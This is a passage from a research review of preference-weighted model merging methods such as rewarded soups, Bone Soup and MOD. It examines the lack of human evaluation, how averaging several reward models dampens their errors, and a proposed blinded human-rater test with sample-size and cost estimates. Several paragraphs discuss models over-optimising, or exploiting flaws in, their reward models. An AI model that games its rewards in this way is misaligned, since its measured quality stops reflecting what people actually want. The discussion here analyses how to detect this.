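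The only human judge in the study was one of its authors, who judged the captions first as a picture-book reader and then as a magazine editor, and in each role preferred those from the model fitted to that role. No study from 2025 or 2026 was found in which outside raters judged a merged model controlled by preference weights. Xie and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation among their limitations, and He and colleagues write that human evaluation "would provide stronger evidence" than their reward models.

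Such studies are feasible. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), people compared the results of three methods for finding a response that suited them, without knowing which method had produced which result. The gains seen with simulated users carried over to real ones. The paper's system picks from a fixed pool of responses, so the result is not direct evidence about merging.

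### Several imperfect rewards

Rame and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can exploit flaws in a reward, but they argue that using several different rewards reduces the damage from flaws in any one of them. They suggest this could help with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case for combining reward models.

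The statistics support the argument when the rewards measure the same quality. If n reward models have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of c, the variance of the average error is

σ² [c + (1 − c)/n]

With five independent reward models, the typical error falls to 45 per cent of its original size. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might for reward models trained on similar data, it falls only to 77 per cent. Some of Rame and colleagues' assistant tests fit this description, because their reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in design and training.

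Helpfulness and harmlessness are different qualities, so a reward model for one can't be used to check a reward model for the other. A rewarded soup with all the weight on helpfulness therefore keeps whatever faults its one reward model reinforced. Bone Soup's mixed rewards may reduce this problem. Xie and colleagues attribute their steadier training to the rewards offsetting one another's errors, but they measured the resulting quality with the same rewards.

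Rame and colleagues tested captions on measures not used in training, and merging improved those scores too. They also averaged five models, each trained on a different caption metric. The averaged model beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, for which earlier researchers had already optimised the starting model. These results are evidence that the models did more than exploit their own metrics. However, the metrics are all similar, so these tests would not reveal a fault they share.

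Shi and colleagues are more cautious about their own results with MOD. They write that, because of over-optimisation, "solely showing higher rewards is not a complete argument" for a new method. They couldn't directly measure how far MOD had moved from the starting model, so they printed sample answers to show that it hadn't moved far. Readers can spot an obvious collapse into nonsense this way, but they can't tell from a few examples whether people prefer one method's answers to another's.

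### A test with people

A convincing test would use systems that researchers already compare, such as a rewarded soup, Bone Soup, MOD and MORLHF, at the same preference weights. The evaluator would score every answer with the training rewards and with at least two held-out reward models for each objective. The held-out models should use different human data and a different base model from the training reward models, or they may repeat the same mistakes. If Bone Soup scores highest on the training rewards but not on the held-out ones, over-optimisation is the likely reason.

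Human raters would then see pairs of answers to the same prompt, in random order, without knowing which methods or weights produced them. They would say which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. From these separate judgements, the evaluator could draw a Pareto front and compare it with the front from the reward scores. Some raters should also say which answer they would rather receive, since a user's overall preference need not be a weighted sum of the two.

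The raters also need to compare answers from the same method at different weights. In *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of activation steering, three raters who didn't know the model or the strength of the steering identified its intended effect more than 85 per cent of the time for one model, but only 64 per cent in one test of another. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, people recognised text written for elementary readers 78 per cent of the time and text for advanced readers 73 per cent, but text for the level in between only 63 per cent. Answers from a merged model at neighbouring weights are likely to be even harder to tell apart.

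The earlier statistical model gives a rough idea of how many comparisons this would take. The table is based on the assumptions that ρ = 0.66 and that moving a weight from 0 to 1 raises its reward in even steps, by a total of one standard deviation of the difference between two answers. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Difference in weight | Raters who pick the intended answer | Comparisons needed |
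|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 2,800 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 710 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 180 |
| 1 | 75% | 30 |

If the results looked like this, then even with perfect rank agreement at steps of 0.1, a user could hardly ever see the difference between one step and the next in a single answer. Three or four settings might then serve people as well as 11.

The answers here are short, so human comparisons may be affordable. At two minutes per comparison and 12 dollars an hour, the wage paid in *SHARD*, even the 2,800 comparisons in the first row would cost about 1,100 dollars in wages for each method and objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, however, calls the cost of human analysis "unaffordable".
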